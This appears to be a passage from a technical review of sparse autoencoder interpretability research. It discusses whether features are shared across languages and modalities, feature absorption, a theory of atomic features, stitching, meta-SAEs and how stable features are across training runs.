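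The steering results are probably the best evidence here that a feature can control content separately from format. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. When they steered negatively on a feature that normally predicts the word "smile", the model drew a frown, and with weaker steering it drew a straight mouth. Steering negatively on the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Drawing a frown takes quite different characters in the two formats, so the feature can't simply be promoting certain characters. Features that predict a word changed the drawings more effectively than features that recognize the thing, so the model may use different representations to recognize a smile and to draw one.

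### Colors in codes, words and paintings

Colors allow a similar comparison because web pages can specify them with six-digit codes, such as FF0000 for red. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained an SAE with 131,072 features on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text or image into one vector. They gave the model several hundred color codes and picked eight common features that seemed to respond to the color rather than to patterns in the code.

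They then searched about 90 million texts and 116,000 images of artworks for the items that activated each feature most. The top results included artworks as well as texts in several languages, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. The activation strengths of these eight features were also enough to reproduce how the colors are arranged in the model's own vectors. This suggests that the features capture how colors relate to one another as well as which color is present.

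Peng and colleagues looked only at the five texts and five images that activated each feature most strongly, and they say these examples don't measure how reliably the features work. Shared features are also less surprising in an embedding model than in Claude, because embedding models are meant to give related inputs similar vectors.

### Hand-picked examples and weak activations

Researchers chose all these features as examples because they were interesting. Templeton and colleagues chose their example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They expected abstract features to work across many programming languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete case they had found.

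A few good examples are enough to show that abstract features exist, and the bridge feature alone shows that not every feature is tied to one language. The view that models share much of their content across languages and formats needs more evidence, because examples can't show how much is shared. Measuring that requires counting the features that stay active when only the language or format of a text changes.

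Another criticism is that the labels describe only the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, notes that Claude 3 Opus graded the typical text that activates the bridge feature as irrelevant to the bridge. From the published graph, the post estimates by eye that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and it compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Similarly, an alarm triggered by any activation of the code-error feature would give many false warnings, while one with a high threshold would miss some errors.

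A commenter on the post replied that strong activations affect the model's predictions more than weak ones, so weighting each activation by its strength would be fairer. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point and add that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also found that many weak activations of the bridge feature are on related things, such as other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

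Activation strength isn't always a good guide to a feature's importance, though. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five whose ablation most affected the answer, Sacramento, but it was only the 70th most active feature on the prompt. This doesn't refute the reply, because it compares different features rather than weak and strong activations of the same one, but it suggests caution about ignoring all activations below a threshold.

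The criticism does little to weaken the multilingual result, because the bridge feature was the strongest one in every language shown. It would matter more for counts of shared features, since two texts might both weakly activate a feature that has little to do with either of them.

### Features tied to one modality in CLIP

The strongest evidence against sharing across media comes from models such as CLIP, even though we might expect their training to produce features that fire on both images and text. OpenAI built CLIP to match images with captions. It has one network for images and another for text, and its training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption more similar than those of a mismatched pair.

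Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models that handle images and text. They gave each feature a modality score, which is the image share of its activity:

$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}}$$

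A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. In all four models, almost every feature fired nearly exclusively on either images or text.

*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes most of CLIP's features as cross-modal, which seems to contradict this. But it counts a feature as cross-modal if its image share is within one standard deviation of the average for all features, which can be misleading. Suppose that 60 features have an image share of 5% and 40 have an image share of 95%. The average is 41% and the standard deviation is about 44%, so any feature between −3% and 85% counts as cross-modal. That includes all 60 text features, even though their image share is only 5%.

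Yan and colleagues describe two features that mainly respond to images. One fires on repeating patterns and the other on objects that are partly ocean blue. Of two features that mainly respond to text, one fires on happy couples and the other on strong emotion. Some features may therefore belong to one modality because their content is hard to express in the other. The content itself would then differ, so this wouldn't be content-form entanglement.

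Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested for entanglement directly. They write the vectors for an image and its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions in images and in text. If the model kept concepts fully apart from modality, the two directions would be the same. To estimate them, the researchers trained one SAE on images and another on captions. They then took 65 kinds of object that people had labeled in the images, and found the feature in each SAE that best detected each kind.

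The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Any two separately trained SAEs would differ somewhat, but pairs trained on the same modality had more similar features than an image SAE and a text SAE did.

Some of the difference between images and captions seems to vary from concept to concept. A constant difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because if every image vector contained the same extra "image" component, the fixed offset in the image SAE could absorb it and the features would not need to include it.

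This also explains why an SAE trained on both modalities has so few shared features. If a concept's two directions are 61 degrees apart, one feature pointing halfway between them would leave about a quarter of each vector's squared length unexplained. Two features could represent both directions exactly, and an image or a caption would still activate only one of them. The second feature takes up space in the dictionary but doesn't make the description less sparse. Lee and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an SAE with enough features will use a separate one for each direction, while an SAE with too few has to merge some directions. A larger dictionary may have fewer cross-modal features because it is more accurate.

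A defender of the shared view can reply that 0.489 is still a high similarity, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Papadimitriou and colleagues also report that many features that fire on only one modality are nearly perpendicular to the directions that distinguish images from text, so these features seem to represent mostly content.

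They also looked for pairs of features that connect the two modalities. Their Bridge Score is high when one feature fires on an image, the other fires on the matching caption, and the two features' directions are similar. A feature for dogs in images and another for dogs in captions could score highly as a pair, even though neither fires on both. On this account, CLIP connects the content of images and text through pairs of similar features instead of single shared ones.

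The same reasoning applies to the evidence from Claude. If the model's direction for an image of the bridge were 61 degrees from its direction for text about the bridge, a feature trained on text could still activate on the image at about half strength. The SAE would have no separate image feature, because it was trained only on text. Responses to images therefore show that the two representations overlap, but not that they are the same. Training an SAE on Claude's activations for both text and images would be a better test.

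CLIP may also be a poor guide to language models, because its two networks share no layers. In a language model that accepts images, both kinds of input pass through many of the same layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) examines a version of Google's Gemma 2 that receives images from CLIP. The researchers left both models unchanged and trained only a linear connection between them. Gemma's existing language features gradually came to represent the images as they passed through its layers. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used steering and patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to confirm that visual features help multimodal models connect images with concepts.

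This sharing may come too late to be of much use. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how models that accept images perform the same task on an image and on text, and finds that they use different components for each. The representations of the image become similar to those of the text only in later layers. Copying these later representations back into earlier layers reduced the gap in performance between images and text by a third on average, so the models could evidently use the more text-like representations when they were available earlier.

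## The view that the sparsity penalty merges content with form

In CLIP, an SAE learns separate features for images and text because the model's own directions for them differ. But as Till argued in reply to Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, an SAE could also learn context-specific features from a model that represents content and form entirely separately, because one feature for a common combination of the two incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two features.

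Till's example is a layer with three features. Two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. Ideally, an SAE with three entries would learn one for each feature. It may instead learn "the first alone", "the second alone" and "both together", and leave out the rare feature. This causes an error whenever the rare feature occurs, but if that happens seldom enough, the SAE still has a lower total loss, because it represents the common pair with one active entry instead of two.

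A larger dictionary would have room for the rare feature. Till doubts that this would solve the problem, because two features can occur together in many proportions, and the SAE might use its extra entries for different mixtures of the common features.

### What a combined feature saves

Suppose a model represents some content with a direction $c$ and a form with a perpendicular direction $f$, both of length 1. When both are present at strength 1, the activation vector is $c + f$. An SAE can reconstruct this vector from two separate features, or from one feature with direction $(c+f)/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2}$.

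| | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost | 2 | About 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Entries for this pair | 2 | 1 |
| Entries for 100 concepts in 5 forms | 105 | 500 |

Combining two features lowers the sparsity penalty even when their strengths are unequal. At strengths $a$ and $b$, separate features have a total L1 penalty of $a + b$, while a combined feature in the right proportion has a penalty equal to the length of the vector, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is always smaller. A JumpReLU SAE's penalty is a fixed amount per active feature, so replacing two features with one halves it.

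The encoder can also compute when to activate a combined feature by adding the readings along $c$ and $f$ and subtracting 1. The result is 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is.

A combined feature takes fewer dictionary entries for a single pair of content and form, but separate features can be reused across pairs. A dictionary with 105 entries can cover all 500 combinations only by keeping content and form separate. One with 500 entries can give each combination its own feature, which reduces the L1 penalty by 29% without losing accuracy. The abstract features would therefore disappear as the dictionary grew, even if the model stayed the same.

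Between these sizes, combinations compete with missing concepts for entries. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and one entry is free. Using it for a combination reduces the loss by about 0.06 each time the combination occurs. Using it for a concept the SAE would otherwise miss removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, which reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the concept occurs. The combination therefore gets the entry if it is more than about 15 times as common as the missing concept. (This ignores the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.) Topics and languages differ in frequency by much more than that, so an SAE could have a feature for the combination of a common concept with English and no feature for a rare concept.

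Combined features would also form clusters like those Bricken and colleagues found. Two combined features with the same content but different forms have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if all the model's own directions are perpendicular.

### How a narrow feature takes cases from a broad one

This arithmetic shows that combining features can lower the sparsity penalty, but not that trained SAEs combine them. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the first letters of words, which are easy to check. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and asked for the first letter of another. They then compared the SAE features active on that word with a linear probe for the letter.

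One SAE for layer 3 has a feature that seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fires instead. The cosine similarity between the "short" feature's direction and the probe's is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature would.

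Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, ablating what was left had no significant effect. The model was evidently using the part of the "short" feature that points along "starts with S" to identify the first letter. Chanin and colleagues use the term absorption for cases where a broad feature fails to fire because a narrower feature that includes its direction fires instead.

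Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. One SAE for layer 0 has separate features for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and capital "L", a split by form that follows a clear rule. But nobody who looked at the top examples for a "starts with S" feature would guess that it doesn't fire on "short".

To measure absorption, the researchers first find the feature or features that represent a letter. They include an extra feature only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a feature is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it covers.) They then collect the tokens on which the probe gets the letter right but none of these features fires. A token counts as absorbed if ablating one feature affects the model's answer clearly more than ablating any other, and that feature's direction has a cosine similarity with the probe's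 of more than 0.025. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Both results fit Till's argument, since a larger dictionary has more room for narrow features and a stronger penalty favors them more. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma and a smaller number of L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. The rate varied widely between letters.

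These figures are probably too low, because the measure does not count cases where the broad feature still fires weakly or where several narrow features share its direction. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because at around layer 18 the model copies the letter to the position where it will write its answer. Ablating features on the original word then no longer has much effect.

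Absorption is unusually likely with first letters, because "short" always starts with S. Content and form are rarely tied so closely, so we expect absorption mainly where a word or idea belongs to one language or format. The Arabic feature that doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", where another feature fires instead, may be an example, though Bricken and colleagues didn't test whether that other feature contains the Arabic feature's direction.

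Absorption can lead to an undercount of abstract features. If an SAE has a feature for overdue books and a narrower one for overdue books in French, the broad feature may stay off in French texts. It would then look context-specific, even if the model represents overdue books the same way in every language.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four entries. The SAE learned all four features correctly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the entry for the narrower feature learned the sum of both directions, and the entry for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower one was present.

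They also proved that this lowers the L1 cost. Let $b$ be the broad direction and $n$ the narrow one, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The narrow feature gets the direction $n + \delta b$. When both are present, it fires at strength 1 and the broad feature fires at $1 - \delta$, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,b + (n + \delta b) = b + n$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The total strength is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty always falls as absorption increases. The proof leaves out the length of the narrow direction, which grows with $\delta$. If the penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, as in the loss for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs, it becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, the same reduction as for the combined feature above.

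The proof applies only to SAEs of this form. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result for L1 penalties that makes no assumption about how the data arose. In an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. To see why, suppose a narrow feature fires only alongside a broad one, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions. Adding a small amount $\delta$ of the broad direction to the narrow one lowers the broad feature's strength by $\delta$ for each unit of the narrow feature's strength, but lengthens the narrow direction by only about $\delta \cos\theta$. The change therefore lowers the L1 penalty by about $\delta(1-\cos\theta)$ per unit of the narrow feature's strength, which is positive unless the two directions are the same.

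Dorrell applies this to base64. An L1 penalty makes it unstable for a dictionary to have both a general base64 feature and one for encoded text, a seemingly natural arrangement. The lack of a general feature in the larger dictionary is therefore little evidence that the model has none. But the penalty doesn't explain why the features split where they do. An SAE can separate encoded text from other base64 data only if the model's activations differ between them, so Bricken and colleagues' example still shows that the model distinguishes the two.

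Absorption can occur even if the narrow feature sometimes appears without the broad one. In the toy setting, when the narrow feature appeared with the broad one 95% of the time, the broad feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Co-occurrence also seems to affect absorption in real models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting co-occurrence patterns in the text reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

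Absorption can also help a TopK SAE by freeing one of its $k$ places for another feature. *C²R* (2026) proves that TopK and L1 both favor splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption in a toy TopK SAE with $k = 2$, but their probabilities imply that 2.14 features were present on average, so the SAE was slightly short of places. Freeing a place helps little if the SAE has no other feature to put in it, and their test doesn't show whether absorption would still occur with a larger $k$.

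If L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy setting with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, and let the SAE use only 5 at a time. An SAE with exactly the right features had a mean squared error of 4.88. A trained SAE reached 2.73 by adding parts of correlated features to each one. If two features tend not to occur together, the SAE adds a negative amount of each to the other, so a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Languages also tend not to occur together, so language features might mix in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

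A strong penalty can also work in the opposite direction and replace narrow features with a broad one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. In their setting, each narrow direction is a shared direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$, and $k$ of them are active at once. The SAE can use $k$ narrow features with no error, or one broad feature with an error of $\alpha^2 k$. With a flat charge of $\lambda$ per active feature, the broad feature is cheaper when

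$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two narrow features active, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although the broad feature remains. If only one narrow feature is active at a time, there is no such threshold, because the broad feature adds an error without reducing the sparsity penalty. Most text is in one language at a time, so in an SAE with enough entries, one feature for a concept has no advantage of this kind over a separate feature for each language.

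### The theory of atomic features

So far, larger dictionaries seem likely to contain more and more combinations. Peng and colleagues agree that SAEs learn combined features, but argue that a large enough dictionary with a suitable L0 separates them again. They start from a postulate about the model's vector $f(x)$ for an input $x$:

$$f(x) = A z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the direction of an atomic feature, a basic unit of the model's own representation. There are $M$ of these, and at most $K$ are active on any input, at positive strengths $z_i(x)$. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

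$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This means that no vector has two different descriptions with $K$ features each. If one did, the difference between the descriptions would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and would add up to zero, which the condition rules out.

Their uniqueness theorem concerns any other dictionary $B$ that also describes every input exactly, as $f(x) = B u(x)$, and meets the same kind of condition. Suppose it has $m$ features, with at most $k$ active. The theorem holds if any one of these is true:

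- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

In each case, $B$ and $u$ must equal $A$ and $z$, except for the order of the features. So no exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ active features, and a smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ on some input.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is handy until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler.

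The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which a combined feature described content and form with one active feature instead of two, because the two assume different inputs. The theorem assumes that every set of $K$ atomic features occurs together, and in so many proportions that no finite number of fixed mixtures could cover them all. In the example, content and form always had equal strength, so one mixture was enough. If their proportions vary freely, a combined feature is exact for only one proportion. How much Till's argument matters for real models therefore depends partly on how much these proportions vary.

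Real SAEs probably have fewer entries than the model has atomic features, and their reconstructions are never exact. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active. Put these shares in order from the most common feature to the rarest, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of all those after the first $m$. Suppose an SAE has $m$ features and allows $K$ to be active, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Then it recovers every atomic feature for which

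$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

A feature is recovered if some SAE feature has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the SAE recovers rarer features while keeping the common ones.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of $m$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recovered many more features than guaranteed.

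The recovery principle assumes that any two atomic features sometimes occur apart. This isn't true of a parent feature such as "pet" and a child feature such as "dog", because the parent is active whenever the child is. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a hierarchical version for $N$ families, each with one parent and two children, where an active family always has its parent and exactly one child active. Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which family $i$ is active, and $T(n)$ adds up the shares of all but the $n$ most common families. If

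$$p_i \ge C\, T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

then the SAE has separate features that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each of the two children. The $m/3$ reflects the three features that each family needs.

This version guarantees when the features fire but not their directions. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the parent and child directions, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$, then for any $\mu \ge 0$

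$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\, a_p + z_c\, (a_c - \mu a_p)$$

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, so the data can't be used to tell which directions are right. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\mu$. The parent's strength would then fall below zero on inputs where the child is much stronger than the parent, but an SAE feature can't have a negative strength. Peng and colleagues allow for such inputs. The proof by Chanin and colleagues excludes them by fixing both strengths at 1.

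The theory also has no L1 penalty. The SAE may use up to $K$ features, and using fewer has no benefit. Under an L1 penalty, however, Dorrell's result rules out a child feature that fires only with its parent. The hierarchical principle is therefore a reason to expect broad features in large TopK SAEs with a well-chosen $k$, but a much weaker reason to expect them in SAEs with an L1 penalty, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

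### One, two or three features for pets

Peng and colleagues use the pet family to explain why a broad feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and later come back. The SAE learns different features depending on how many dictionary entries it gives the family. The errors below assume that dogs and cats are equally common, that the three atomic directions are perpendicular, and that every strength is 1.

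| Entries | Directions learned | Active on a text about a dog | A feature for all pets? | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet, with a little dog and cat | 1 | Yes | 25% |
| 2 | Pet + dog; pet + cat | 1 | No | 0% |
| 3 | Pet; dog; cat | 2 | Yes | 0% |

With one dictionary entry, the SAE learns a rough pet feature that fires on both dogs and cats. With two, it does best by learning a composite feature for each animal, whose direction is the sum of the pet direction and the animal's own direction. Both features include the pet direction, but neither fires on all pets. With three entries, the SAE can learn a pet feature again.

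The third entry helps only when the strengths vary, because two composite features already leave no error when every strength is 1. Suppose a text activates "pet" at 1 and "dog" at 0.5. The composite feature for dogs then leaves 10% of the vector's squared length unexplained, while separate features leave none. The SAE must also be allowed two active features for the family, so a low L0 can keep the composite features in place no matter how large the dictionary is.

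Composite features can also combine more loosely related concepts. In a 4,096-feature SAE, Peng and colleagues found one that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. They think the San Francisco features clustered around Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature are also composites that share a direction for the city, and that the sparsity penalty on those SAEs was too strong. On this account, San Francisco split into eleven features because Claude's SAE was at the middle stage in the table. Peng and colleagues used two embedding models to test the prediction that broad features return.

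### Where content and form may not fit the theory

The recovery principle assumes that exactly $K$ atomic features are active on every input, and that the SAE uses the same $K$. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and it presumably varies between inputs. A code comment in French that quotes an English error message probably needs more features than a line of plain English. An SAE with the same $k$ for both could have enough active features for the plain English and still merge content with form in the comment. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that $k$ doesn't have to be exactly right, but they don't suggest that it can be far too low.

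Another difficulty is that some content almost always appears in one form. The recovery principle requires that, whenever one atomic feature is active, any other is absent at least a fraction $\rho$ of the time. If 999 in every 1,000 texts about some point of French grammar are in French, $\rho$ can be at most 0.001. In the proof, $C$ grows in inverse proportion to $\rho$ once $\rho$ is small, so the guarantee covers only features that are correspondingly more common. Two atomic features that always occur together cannot be separated. For example, an SAE can distinguish Arabic script from the Arabic language only if its training data includes text such as Farsi or romanized Arabic.

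Peng and colleagues apply the condition on directions to the SAE's dictionary as well as to the atomic features, which excludes any dictionary with a full grid of combined features. For example, a dictionary might have features for books in English, books in French, bridges in English and bridges in French, each the sum of a content direction and a language direction. Then "book in English" plus "bridge in French" gives the same vector as "book in French" plus "bridge in English". The condition forbids such equal sums whenever $K$ is at least 2. But ordinary SAE training doesn't rule out such a grid, and Till's argument gives us reason to expect one. The recovery principle therefore doesn't show that a real SAE would avoid it.

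The theory also does not establish whether the atomic features are abstract. If a model represents overdue books differently in French and in English, then "overdue book in French" could be an atomic feature, and a large enough SAE should recover it. In that case the context-specific feature would come from the model, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture. To test this, we would have to check whether the feature's direction is close to the sum of a direction for overdue books and a direction for French, and whether those two directions also account for the model's activations on other subjects and in other languages.

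## The view that no dictionary size shows the model's own units

The theory of atomic features assumes that a model has one correct set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of it. Leask and colleagues doubt that an SAE of any size finds such a set. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no feature that divides into smaller ones.

On this view, one broad "overdue book" feature in a small dictionary and three narrow ones in a larger dictionary describe the same activations in two ways, and neither description is closer to the model's own units. If this is right, then when a feature splits by language in a larger dictionary, the split shows how the dictionary changed with size, but not whether the model stores content together with form.

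### Stitching two dictionaries together

Features found in a larger SAE but not in a smaller one may contain new information or only divide up information the smaller one already has. Leask and colleagues test this by stitching, or moving features from the larger SAE into the smaller one, and measuring the reconstruction error. A feature with new information should lower the error, while one that repeats existing information should raise it because the stitched SAE then adds nearly the same direction twice.

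They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of SAEs, the procedure is as follows:

1. For every feature in the larger SAE, find the feature in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), classify the feature as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, classify it as a reconstruction feature. Link it to every feature in the smaller SAE that is above the threshold, and swap each linked group in the smaller SAE for its counterparts in the larger one.

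Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the results of adding each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE, one at a time:

| Type of feature | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features at once lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest features in the smaller SAE respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and their cosine similarity with it is at most about 0.35. Both SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately when the "make sure" feature is active, but the error rises twice as much in the smaller SAE.

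Bussmann and Leask admit that the 0.7 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the reconstruction features also lowered the error. But nearly all the features below the threshold lowered it, so the smaller SAE was clearly missing something.

Swapping in the reconstruction features mostly makes the description sparser. Some of these features each resemble several features in the smaller SAE, as we would expect if they were combinations. Bussmann and Leask also built an SAE by collecting only the novel features from a series of progressively larger SAEs. With 40,214 features, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these stitched SAEs use many more features per token. One with 10,485 features had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

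Stitching shows only that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Bricken and colleagues could accept this, because their conjecture is about an unlimited dictionary. To challenge the conjecture, Leask and colleagues also need to show that the narrow features of large dictionaries aren't basic.

### Breaking down the Einstein feature

For this they use a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It rewrites each direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few meta-features:

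$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-feature $j$, $g_{ij}$ is its strength in feature $i$, and most strengths are zero. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It used an average of four meta-features per direction.

One feature in the GPT-2 SAE represents Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE divides it into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Because of the last one, this narrow feature's direction seems to include spelling as well as meaning. A feature for rugby similarly includes a meta-feature for words that start with R, along with others for sports and Ireland. This resembles the "short" feature that had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Some meta-features don't make sense, such as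 the one for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system.

To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the other four options were random features. Knowing that a feature relates to sports would usually be enough to identify a feature for rugby.

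The meta-features also had directions similar to those of the features in an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained just the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. The features of a large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of the features of a small one.

The decomposition is only approximate, because the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part of the narrow feature could include a direction specific to Einstein that none of the broad features contain.

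A meta-SAE can also split a feature into parts that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model had separate basic features for Einstein, Curie and Bohr, with similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. A meta-SAE could save space by learning the direction they share, and we would label that direction "scientists", even if the model never represented scientists in general.

The decomposition also works in the other direction. Peng and colleagues wrote the features of a 4,096-feature SAE as combinations of features from a 131,072-feature SAE, and treated the larger SAE's features as the basic ones. Since each dictionary's features can be built from the other's, we can't tell from decomposition alone which are the model's own units.

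### Different features from different random starts

If SAEs recovered the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

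Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fires on characters inside longer words. Features for percent signs and for adverbs such as "often" appeared in both SAEs. A context-specific feature can therefore be easy to interpret in one dictionary and missing from another, even when both were trained on the same model and data.

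Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to measure how reliably features reappear. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder's weights didn't have to match.

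Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which they fire | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a substring | 11% | 39% |
| Labels that mention a phrase | 32% | 4% |

The unstable features tend to be rarer and to respond to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and pieces of words. Ablating them also worsened the model's predictions much less than ablating stable features did, even though the researchers ablated four times as many unstable features to allow for their rarity.

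In reply to Leask and colleagues, one could therefore argue that common features are stable and only rare ones depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent features appeared in all nine SAEs and the least frequent in only one, although quite a few unshared features fired more often than shared ones. Peng and colleagues report that common features are also more likely to persist across dictionary sizes.

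The reply has some force, but a stable feature isn't necessarily one of the model's own units. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable kind they tested. With about 62 active features per token, only 0.3% of these SAEs' features were unstable, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. Yet an L1 penalty favors combined features, and a combined feature will be stable if every training run combines the same content with the same form.

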